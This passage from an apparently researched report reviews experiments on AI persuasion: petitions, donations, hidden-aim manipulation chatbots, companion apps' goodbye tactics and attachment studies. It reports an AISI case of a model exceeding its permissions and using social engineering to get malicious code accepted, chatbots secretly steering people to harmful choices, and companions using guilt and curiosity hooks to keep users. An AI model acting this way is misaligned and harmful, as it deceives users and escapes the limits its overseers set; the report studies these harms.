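In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from the comparison with human experts in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and asked for their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. A single conversation months before a vote would therefore have little influence on it, though nobody knows what repeated conversations would do.

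Opinions that people form with little thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI's rapid messages had merely overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than that of slower human persuaders. At the follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. Both percentages are rough, but there is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster.

### How fair the test of emotion has been

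These results suggest that facts change opinions more than feelings do when AI is the persuader, but the models, which use facts well, may hardly have attempted emotional appeals. None of the eight prompts in the *Levers* experiments told a model to make anyone afraid, angry or guilty. Storytelling and moral reframing came closest, and neither has to arouse much feeling. The prompts that Lin and colleagues used also left little room for fear or anger, and models tend towards logical appeals and encouragement anyway.

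Emotional appeals may also be less persuasive when they come from an AI. The storytelling prompt asked for personal experiences, which a language model doesn't have, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such strategies may fail because people see AI as less empathic. They stress that their results apply to how current models carry out these strategies, and don't show that the strategies are weak in general.

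Two findings count against this defence of emotion. In the comparison with experts, human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, even though a person was telling the stories. But the persuaders chose and reported their own strategies, so the comparison wasn't randomised. In the *Levers* experiments, the reward model learned only which replies changed minds, without being told to prefer facts, yet the replies it chose from the downloadable models contained more claims. It could choose only among replies to the same prompt, however, so it couldn't replace a factual approach with an emotional one.

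A better test would vary facts and feeling separately. The charity could run four versions of its chatbot, with many facts or few, and with a vivid account of the sow's suffering or a neutral one. The vivid and neutral versions would need to match in length, speed and number of claims. Participants would report how much pity or guilt they felt and what they thought of the ban. If the vivid version aroused more pity but didn't raise support, that would be evidence that emotion doesn't persuade. If it aroused no more pity than the neutral one, the prompt would have failed and the test couldn't show whether emotion persuades. The effects of the prompts in the *Levers* experiments differed by only a few points, so a convincing test would need thousands of participants.

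## What gets people to act after talking to AI

Chatbots change opinions most when their prompts call for facts, but the experiments that showed this measured stated opinions, and hardly any of the prompts asked for strong feeling. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to arouse empathy and outrage, and counted signatures and money as well as ratings.

### Signatures, money and effort

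The researchers ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. The September experiment used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The March experiment used four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each experiment covered eight real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and voting reform. One petition, from the charity Compassion in World Farming, called for an end to the suffering of mother pigs. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

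A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September and 19.7 in March. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, a press report (Faisal, 2026), puts the change at about 21% to about 40%, which matches the March figure and is almost a doubling. Better prompts explain only part of the improvement since September. Both experiments included a prompt telling the model to give facts about the issue, which added about 12 points in September and 16 in March. Newer models or different petitions presumably account for the increase for that prompt.

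Participants could also help the organisation behind the petition in other ways.

| Act | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp (September), +19.7 pp (March) |
| Leaving money they had raised with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 pp (September) |
| Directing 25p from the researchers to the organisation | +6.1 pp (March) |
| Giving away part of their own bonus of 50p to £4 | +4.9% of the bonus, or about 8p (September) |
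| Clicking up to 100 times to raise 3p a click | +2.3 clicks (September) |

The table doesn't give an exact ranking because the units differ, but the effects look smaller where the act required money or effort. The extra clicks came partly from a single petition on child poverty, and without that petition the effect was no longer statistically reliable. Vlasceanu and colleagues found a similar pattern with effort in their 63-country study of climate messages, where no message got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for trees.

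Both groups saw the same signing page, so an easier form can't explain the difference. Politeness might explain some of it. A person who has just spent seven minutes being urged to sign in a paid study may do so to be agreeable or because they think the researchers expect it. Giving a real name and email address and accepting updates is a bigger commitment than moving a rating from 5 to 6, but it is still small enough that some people might make it out of politeness.

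Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions. Their chatbots' effects were comparable to those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and in many cases larger. But some of the earlier studies took place in the field, where people could ignore the message or walk away, so the comparison probably favours the chatbots.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

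In March, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. They tested each prompt on about 1,000 participants and compared these groups with a control group of about 2,000.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any or none of the strategies below | +23.7 |
| If-then planning | Help the person plan when, where and how they will act | +21.2 |
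| Escalating commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images, by having the person imagine another's position, and by stressing injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they failed to act | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Encourage the person to see themselves as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
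| Impact information | Give concrete evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | +16.2 |

The paper's main text gives figures for four of these effects. The other four appear only in a chart, but the paper's ranking places them between 16.2 and 20.6 pp. Since all eight strategies averaged 19.7 pp, these four must have averaged about 19 pp.

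Most of the strategies come from research on how people influence each other. If-then planning, which also helps people build habits, has the reader make a plan such as "when I finish this chat, I'll open the petition". Escalating commitment relies on people's wish to be consistent with what they have already said. The model might first get a reader to agree that animals shouldn't suffer needlessly, then to say they would like to help, and then to promise to sign. Identity labelling relies on people's wish to act consistently with their self-image. One of the two information prompts would have the model explain how sows live, and the other would have it explain what a signature can do about it.

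Two of the strategies, emotional activation and anticipated regret, tested emotion directly. Both clearly worked, as did all the other strategies. If about 21% of people would have signed anyway, emotional activation, which appealed to empathy and outrage, raised that to between 37% and 42%. But three other strategies did at least as well, and two of those, planning and commitment, don't depend on arousing strong feelings.

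The most direct comparison of emotional and factual appeals is between emotional activation and issue information. Emotional activation did better, but by at most 4.4 pp, and with groups of this size the uncertainty is about 4 pp either way. Other small gaps in the table mean little for the same reason. If all eight strategies worked equally well, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 pp between the best and the worst, and the actual gap was 7.5 pp. In a joint test of all eight, the differences were larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.002), so the combined strategy very probably does beat issue information, though it is unclear whether it beats if-then planning.

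A weak prompt doesn't seem to be the reason emotion failed to stand out. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they had experienced the intended effect of each of the seven separate strategies, and each strategy generally scored highest on its own intended effect. The ratings are self-reported, and the researchers didn't test the same content in neutral words. But the models had at least tried to arouse feeling, which they had hardly done in the experiments on opinion. The combined strategy scored high on nearly every effect, so some of its success may also have come from emotion.

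The emotional activation prompt called for both empathy and outrage, and outrage may have been an odd choice. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research which found that outrage helps an online petition spread but doesn't always get people to sign it. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and Kantorowicz, 2026) tested 17 ways to encourage climate advocacy among more than 31,000 Americans and found that messages about collective impact and positive emotions worked best. Neither study used chatbots. Because the prompt combined empathy and outrage, its result could hide a strong effect of one and a weak effect of the other. None of the eight prompts was meant to frighten people, although fear is the most researched emotion.

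The test may also have understated how well if-then planning works, because participants could sign as soon as the conversation ended. Plans help most when hours or days pass between deciding and acting. If-then planning did well anyway, which suggests either that it would do even better with a delay or that it worked here for another reason, such as making participants feel that signing was already settled.

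Escalating commitment shows that unemotional influence can be less fair than an emotional appeal. A vivid and accurate description of the cage at least directs attention to the pigs, whereas someone may sign at the end of a series of growing requests because refusing would look inconsistent, whatever they now think about the cages. On Klenk's account, that would be manipulation if whoever runs the chatbot doesn't care whether the requests show people any reason to sign.

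### Why changed minds don't predict signatures

Issue information was the weakest strategy for getting signatures, but among the best at changing opinions. In September, the issue-information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of 200 other prompts, yet it had almost the same effect on signing (about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the mixture). In March, it raised the signing rate by 16 percentage points, compared with an average of 20 for the other seven strategies. Participants received these prompts at random, so this is good evidence that the best approach for changing opinions isn't the best for getting signatures.

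The researchers then checked whether this held across all their conditions. In September there were 15, each combining one of the five models with one of three kinds of persuasive prompt. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in March, it was 0.18. Both correlations should have been close to 1 if effects on opinion were a good guide to effects on behaviour.

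There are too few conditions to establish that the true correlation is zero. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions in the September data, which would fit a moderate positive relationship, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight in the March data, which would fit even a fairly strong one. Noise also pulls such correlations towards zero. The statistic that tests for differences between the eight strategies was 22.4, and it would average 7 if all of them were equally effective, so chance alone would produce roughly a third of the variation in their effects on signing. The September result does rule out a match close enough for researchers to use ratings as a substitute for acts.

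A second correlation makes the finding more convincing. Across the same 15 conditions, the amount participants said they had learned from the conversation had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on opinion (interval roughly 0.65 to 0.96) but −0.15 with the effect on signing (roughly −0.61 to 0.39). The intervals don't overlap, and 15 conditions were evidently enough to detect a strong relationship. In March, after the researchers had preregistered the analysis, the correlations were almost the same (0.85 and −0.16).

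The effect sizes also indicate that most of the additional signatures came from people who became readier to act on about the same level of support. In March, conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations. If people sign whenever their support is above a fixed level, support follows a bell-shaped curve, and 21% would sign without any persuasion, that rise would bring signing to about 26%. For signing to reach 40%, support would have had to rise nearly four times as much. A 7-point scale is crude and may miss some of the change, but it is unlikely to miss that much.

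Nearly all research on AI persuasion measures attitudes, so its findings about whether AI persuades better than people, whether a conversation persuades better than a leaflet, or whether tailoring helps may be correct for opinions but wrong for behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons and measure what people do.

### Moving people who already agree

People's prior opinions still matter to whether they sign. Hackenburg and colleagues separated prior supporters, who had rated their support at 6 or 7 out of 7 before the conversation, from the other participants. The conversations produced signatures mostly among prior supporters, even though they changed opinions mostly among the others.

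Supporters who started at 7 couldn't give a higher rating afterwards, and that limit alone could make opinions seem to change only among non-supporters. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain the pattern. They hadn't planned the analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but the election experiments by Lin and colleagues showed a similar division. People who favoured the other candidate changed their preferences most, while supporters became slightly more likely to say they would vote.

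The division also helps explain why facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but did not stand out for getting signatures. Learning how long a sow spends in a cage may change the mind of a reader who has never thought about pig farming, but it is nothing new to one who gave up pork over it years ago. That second reader may never have come across the petition, or may have meant to sign one and forgotten. Almost any conversation that leads to a clear request might be enough to get their signature, which would explain why eight quite different strategies had such similar effects.

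Campaigners need different audiences and messages depending on whether they want to prompt action or change opinions. A charity that wants signatures would do best to send its chatbot to people who already sympathise. If it wants to change public opinion on cages, it has to reach people who don't, and should judge the chatbot by whether their opinions change, because few of them will sign anything.

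### AI against professional fundraisers

Giving money is a bigger commitment than signing a petition. The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared an AI model with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. To give the canvassers the best chance, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a charity they knew, Save the Children, for which the firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They talked with 1,019 people, and the AI talked with 1,528. After a typed conversation lasting about ten minutes, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

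The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p, compared with a control group that talked about something unrelated. The difference was 14.7p (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p), up from 10.8p in an earlier version of the paper from June 2026. The AI was more than three times as effective, but that ratio is less certain than the difference because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Compared with the canvassers, the AI got 6 percentage points more people to donate, and its donors gave 12.9p more on average.

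The researchers told the model, Claude Opus 4.6, to use impact information (concrete facts about what a donation achieves) but did not tell it to appeal to emotion. Yet when people rated their conversation partner on the seven strategies from the petition experiments, they rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven, including emotional activation. Its largest leads were on if-then planning (15 points out of 100) and escalating commitment (12.6), which the prompt hadn't asked for either. Its lead on impact information was 10.3 points.

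Facts about impact may well arouse feeling. A sentence about what a pound buys for a hungry child is both informative and moving, and a reader would have trouble saying whether the information or the emotion persuaded them. Also, people who had just given money may simply have rated everything about their partner highly. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, and it is more likely because the AI led on all 14 questions, two for each strategy. We therefore can't conclude from the ratings that the AI raised more money by being more emotional.

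The experiment also doesn't show why the AI did so much better. In the comparison on policy opinions, the AI's lead vanished when the researchers slowed it to the speed of a human typist, but the donation experiment had no slowed version. The researchers also chose the AI's strategy, while the canvassers had to type, without the voice and face they might use on a doorstep. The result is good evidence that a chatbot can outdo professionals at raising small sums by text, but it's hard to infer from it how the two would compare at the door.

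### Appeals that people only read

Most appeals for money are one-way messages. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared short fundraising posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people. Each participant saw six posts for six real cancer charities on one page, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, 658 Americans took part, and 16 students trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts. In the second, 642 Americans took part, and 164 members of the public wrote the human posts, competing for $10 prizes.

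In the first experiment, the average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post received 12.7%. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. These differences are real but tiny, amounting to well under a third of a cent per post. Among participants who gave anything, AI posts received 52.7% of the donated money in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second, where an even split would be 50%.

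The instructions invited both the model and the human writers to use emotional language, and the model used more of it. By an automatic word count, its posts were much more positive in tone than the human ones and contained more moral language, but differed little in negative feeling. Models' everyday advice also leans toward pleasant emotions. But the AI posts also had longer words and a wider vocabulary, and Caffier and colleagues compared the wording only afterwards, so it is unclear whether the positive tone brought in the extra money.

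Tailoring posts to the reader had uneven results. Some posts addressed readers of a particular age, gender, political leaning and degree of religious belief. When the reader fit that description, these posts raised more than general posts in the second experiment (13.7% of the bonus against 11.1%) but not in the first. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader never raised more than general ones, and in the first experiment they raised less than correctly tailored posts. A charity with unreliable data about its readers would do better to send everyone the same appeal.

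These results are limited evidence about getting people to act because every participant saw appeals, so there is no control group to show what people would have given without them. Participants also compared six charities side by side and had a fixed sum to divide, so a better post may have shifted money from another cancer charity without making anyone more generous. The petition experiments don't have this second problem, since signing didn't take a signature away from another cause.

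### Hidden aims and explicit tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that steered people towards choices that were bad for them. They gave each of 233 participants three imaginary problems. Some participants had to choose purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, while others dealt with personal difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase could be a product that didn't exist or one with a hidden subscription, and a harmful response to the quarrel could be blaming oneself for everything.

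Participants rated the options before and after talking with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had the secret aim of promoting one of the harmful options and received a description of the participant's personality. A third had the same aim and description, plus a list of established manipulation tactics such as guilt-tripping, charm and false urgency.

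When the topic was a personal problem, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking with the helpful chatbot, 42.3% with the secretly motivated one, and 41.5% with the one that also had the list of tactics. When it was a purchase, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. The paper reports the helpful chatbot's rate for purchases as 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, but both are far below 60%.

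Giving the chatbot a list of tactics apparently made it no more effective, which Sabour and colleagues take to mean that a hidden objective is enough. That is plausible, since language models learn a lot about influence from their training text. It also fits the petition experiments, where the choice of strategy mattered much less than having a persuasive conversation at all. But each group had only about 40 people, too few to rule out that the tactics made the chatbot ten points more or less effective. The model could also choose freely from the list, and it used pleasant tactics more often. For the personal problems, about 46% of its replies tried to make the person feel good and only 5% used guilt, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well guilt would have worked.

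Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. When deciding on purchases, some mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked about one. This happened with 13.2% of those who talked with the plain manipulative chatbot and 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had the list of explicit tactics. These are only about 5 and 11 people, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the explicit tactics made the chatbot's motive easier to notice without making the chatbot more effective.

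All of these results are ratings of invented options, with no real money or friendships at stake. The petition experiments are a reason not to treat changes in ratings as changes in behaviour. The ratings could overstate the effect on behaviour, since people may be more careful with their own money than with an imaginary budget. They could also understate it, since people may give in to pressure in real life that they would resist in a questionnaire.

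### Costlier acts and longer delays

Signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus takes a minute and little or no money. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether such effects extend to acts with higher stakes, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. The evidence on voting is indirect, because Lin and colleagues found an increase in how likely supporters said they were to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *Commercial persuasion in AI-mediated conversations*, as showing that AI can persuade people to buy things.

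How long the effect lasts is as much of a problem as cost. The petition experiments measured signatures within minutes. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and asked again how much they would like to give to Save the Children. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect. This hardly matters to a charity that wants a single signature, since the signature still counts after the feeling fades, but it matters a great deal for monthly donations and anything else people have to decide to do again.

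Some harmful requests have much higher stakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, describes one from the summer of 2026 in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it had permission to do. Among other things, it used social engineering, the manipulation of people to get round security, to try to persuade the maintainer of a piece of public software to accept malicious code.

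*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports that participants in a simulated "pig-butchering" scam trusted a chatbot more than they trusted human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. In real scams of this kind, the scammer typically spends weeks becoming the victim's friend or lover and asks for money only once the victim would find it hard to refuse.

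## Emotional attachment to companion chatbots

A scammer who spends weeks befriending a victim influences them through the relationship, and no single message has to achieve much. Companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants, also build relationships, though their makers usually want customers to keep talking or paying. By contrast, people in the petition and donation experiments talked with a chatbot once, for about ten minutes, and had no reason to care about its approval.

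### How a relationship differs from a message

After a woman has talked to a companion app every evening for some months, the chatbot might ask her to sign the petition against pig cages. Unlike a poster, it already has her attention because she opens the app anyway, and if she ignores the request, it can ask again the next day. She has also told it a great deal about herself. In the game designed by Moore and colleagues, o3 persuaded people more often when it was given information about what they knew and wanted, and a companion chatbot can gather such information over months of conversation.

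She trusts the chatbot because it has been patient with her on bad nights, so she may not check what it says about farms. She may also feel she owes it something, so refusing would feel like letting down a friend. But the relationship could also make the request fail, because if she thought of the chatbot as a confidant, she may be dismayed to find it campaigning.

Psychologists recognise an attachment by four signs. People want to stay close to the other party, feel distress when separated, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to cope with the rest of life. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas's argument that users of companion apps show all four. Some of the evidence is weak (one study had 14 participants), but users of the app Replika rated their companion as closer than anyone except a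 family member.

A companion differs from a celebrity or a favourite object because it answers, and De Freitas adds that it appears to need care. This apparent need could explain why users feel obliged to it. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 whose digital creature died if neglected. Owners looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

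### What companion apps do when users leave

De Freitas and two colleagues studied the moment when a user says goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users say goodbye explicitly, and on some apps more than half do after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from engagement has a reason to delay them.

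The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. Each goodbye came after only four exchanges of messages. Five of the apps used emotionally manipulative tactics, in 37% of their replies on average. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental health and wellbeing, used none. This is limited evidence because it comes from one app, but it shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user.

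To test whether the tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then close the chat or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was in the audit and what people did after it in the experiment. The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

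| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | | 16 | 0.2 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |
| Presses the user with questions | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Acts as if the user may not leave | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |
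| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The hint, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, raised the average number of messages people sent from 0.23 to 3.60. The researchers' figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from this result. The multiple is large because hardly anyone replies to a plain farewell. In absolute terms, people stayed 82 seconds longer and sent three or four more messages.

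The plain farewell also closed the conversation, while most of the other lines invited an answer. A friendly question with no pressure might also have kept people talking, but the experiment didn't include one. Because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, some may not have wanted to leave yet.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased the chatbot's reply had made them. Curiosity partly explained the effect of the hint. Anger was linked to more messages and more words for every tactic, but not to more time, which would be consistent with people staying just long enough to scold the chatbot. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. As in the pen experiment, the evidence for why the messages worked is weaker than the evidence that they worked.

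A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding about curiosity. After a 15-minute chat, the hint raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment almost unchanged. The hint worked equally well after a five-minute chat, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a relationship with the chatbot.

Participants' replies suggest another motive, politeness, which the ratings didn't cover. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once to a manipulative line. About 43% answered politely, 31% out of curiosity and 15% with irritation or discomfort. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One participant offered to come back after eight in the evening after the chatbot had "grabbed" them by the arm.

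These results don't suggest that the most emotional appeal is the most effective. The plea "I exist solely for you, remember?" kept people for the shortest time of the five, while the hint, which worked best, mainly withheld information. But guilt may work better on people who have known a chatbot for longer. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had just met, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year might find the same plea much harder to ignore.

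The tactics can also drive customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and an imaginary app's reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 74 after the line about grabbing the user's arm. Those two lines also made people more willing to warn others about the app and more likely to think its maker deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects. If real customers react the same way, a company that considers only complaints would stop using the pleas but keep the hints.

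Noticing the manipulation seems to weaken it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the announcement of a talk on this research, reports that people who perceived an intent to manipulate them were less inclined to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. This defence may be least useful against the hint, which De Freitas told Karpas people are poor at detecting. However, readers of the imaginary exchange rated all five lines, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Being asked about manipulation may have put them on guard.

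Knowing that a chatbot is a machine probably helps users less than knowing that a particular sentence is there to keep them talking. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

### Four weeks with a friendlier or colder model

A 15-minute chat can't show how attachment develops. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers enrolled 2,028 adults, who talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to very friendly. They also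 assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to have a model that remembered earlier conversations or one that didn't.

The five versions differed in a single number. As a language model processes text, each layer of units passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one. Adding the vector to the numbers in one layer made the first kind of reply more probable:

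new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

With λ at 0, the model behaved as usual. At +1 it joked and claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, and at −1 it was impersonal. The researchers could therefore vary its friendliness in even steps. Users also couldn't persuade the model to change its manner, as they often can when a written instruction sets it.

The next table compares the two friendly versions with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

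| What participants reported | Friendly minus cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 | Gap stayed about the same |
| It understood them | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with friendlier models |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with friendlier models |
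| They would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Over time, people who had a friendly model found it less engaging but became sadder at parting from it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists also see in addiction. The summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, calls the pattern addiction-like, but Kirk and colleagues are more cautious. In severe dependency, people pursue something even though it harms them, whereas the friendly models did no measurable harm to wellbeing. The researchers think it more likely that heavy use crowds out better ways to spend time.

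The two trends are also smaller than the word "addiction" suggests. Engagement with the friendly models fell by only about 3 points over 20 sessions, and rising engagement with the cold models did just as much to narrow the gap between them. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. Some of it may therefore be a reaction to the ending that would have been just as strong if the experiment had stopped earlier.

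The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did. In a separate group who had talked with a model only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, or about 28% of people. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from ratings. The comparison between the groups wasn't randomised, and friendly models didn't get reliably more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

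Moderate friendliness (λ = 0.5) produced the most attachment, and the friendliest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, already fairly close to the most effective level. Friendlier versions also agreed with users more readily in separate tests, which could explain some of the attachment.

Attachment matters for persuasion if it makes people do what a chatbot suggests. The nearest measure in this experiment was reliance, which combined wanting to consult the model between sessions with having used its information or acted on its advice. Friendly models raised reliance by only 2.7 points compared with cold ones. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points, and the gap widened over the month. People who discussed personal matters also grew more comfortable confiding in the model. The topic of conversation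 may therefore influence people more than the model's warmth does, although conversations about personal problems also give people more advice to act on. The model's memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

### From staying longer to doing what it asks

Staying in a chat for another minute takes almost no effort, and it probably doesn't predict acts that take more effort or money. Many of the participants who sent more messages after a manipulative goodbye were repeating that they had to go, which is little evidence that they would give the chatbot money. In the petition experiments, persuasion seemed to have less effect on acts that took money or effort, even though people had just heard a case for them. Time spent in an app is still a behavioural outcome, and valuable to the company, but it isn't a substitute for measuring donations or votes.

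Romance scams are a harsher test because the scammer builds the relationship in order to make the request. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, who exchanged platonic texts with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. At the end, they trusted the AI more, particularly on measures of emotional trust. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human.

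In a group this small, those percentages amount to ten people and four. The partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not professional criminals. Nobody received the request without the week of friendship, so the experiment can't show how much the friendship added. It does show that an AI can gain someone's trust over several days and that some people will then do it a small favour. It is unknown how many would hand over their savings, and testing that this way would be unethical.

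The volunteers also thought the AI they trusted was a person, whereas users of companion apps know they are talking to software. Knowing this might make them more careful with their money, even if it doesn't stop them from becoming attached.

### Harms and benefits

The most serious accusations against companion apps concern the deaths of young users. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that his attachment to one of its chatbots had contributed to his death. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025, which established only that the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim. The parties later agreed to settle, so no court has found that the chatbot was a cause.

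The evidence of milder harm is more direct. TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* describes research by the AI Security Institute on a large online community devoted to AI companions. When the chatbots went down, users reported what they called symptoms of withdrawal, including anxiety, disturbed sleep and neglected responsibilities. These are self-reports, and the most attached users were presumably the most likely to post. But an outage cuts people off whether or not they want to stop, so their reactions provide evidence about attachment that ordinary use doesn't.

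Companions may also be slower to challenge dangerous ideas. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to harmful narratives. It found that, among mainstream models, companions carried a higher risk than general-purpose ones and more often offered uncritical or emotional validation. This finding doesn't show whether users become more extreme.

Despite these harms, many users report that companions comfort them. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, criticize the industry but acknowledge research suggesting that companions offer cheap, accessible support and help relieve loneliness. Users praise them for being available at any hour and for not judging. The Center for Democracy and Technology's report on manipulative chatbot design (CDT, 2026) also cites early evidence of reduced loneliness, alongside its concerns about dependence and financial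 harm. Before De Freitas studied farewells, he and his colleagues had found that companions made people feel less lonely.

The month-long experiment found no such benefit. Friendly models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones did just after a conversation, but this advantage faded, and the friendly models had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (a standardised difference of 0.06). But Kirk and colleagues gave a chatbot to a cross-section of British adults, most of whom were presumably not very lonely. A lonely person who seeks out a companion may benefit more, and an average across the whole population could easily hide that.

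Attachment is not harmful in itself, either. De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment, in which reliable support helps someone cope, from dysfunctional attachment, which can develop when a companion becomes unpredictable, for instance after an abrupt update. A user could be securely attached to an app like Flourish, which offers company and says goodbye when asked. She would probably also be more inclined to trust its advice, whether to call her sister or to buy the premium version.

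## From experiments to whole populations

A companion app already has its user's attention when it asks for something. A charity collecting signatures against pig cages first has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, and most of the people it contacts won't. The number of signatures it gains depends on three things:

extra acts = people contacted × share who engage × change in the probability of acting

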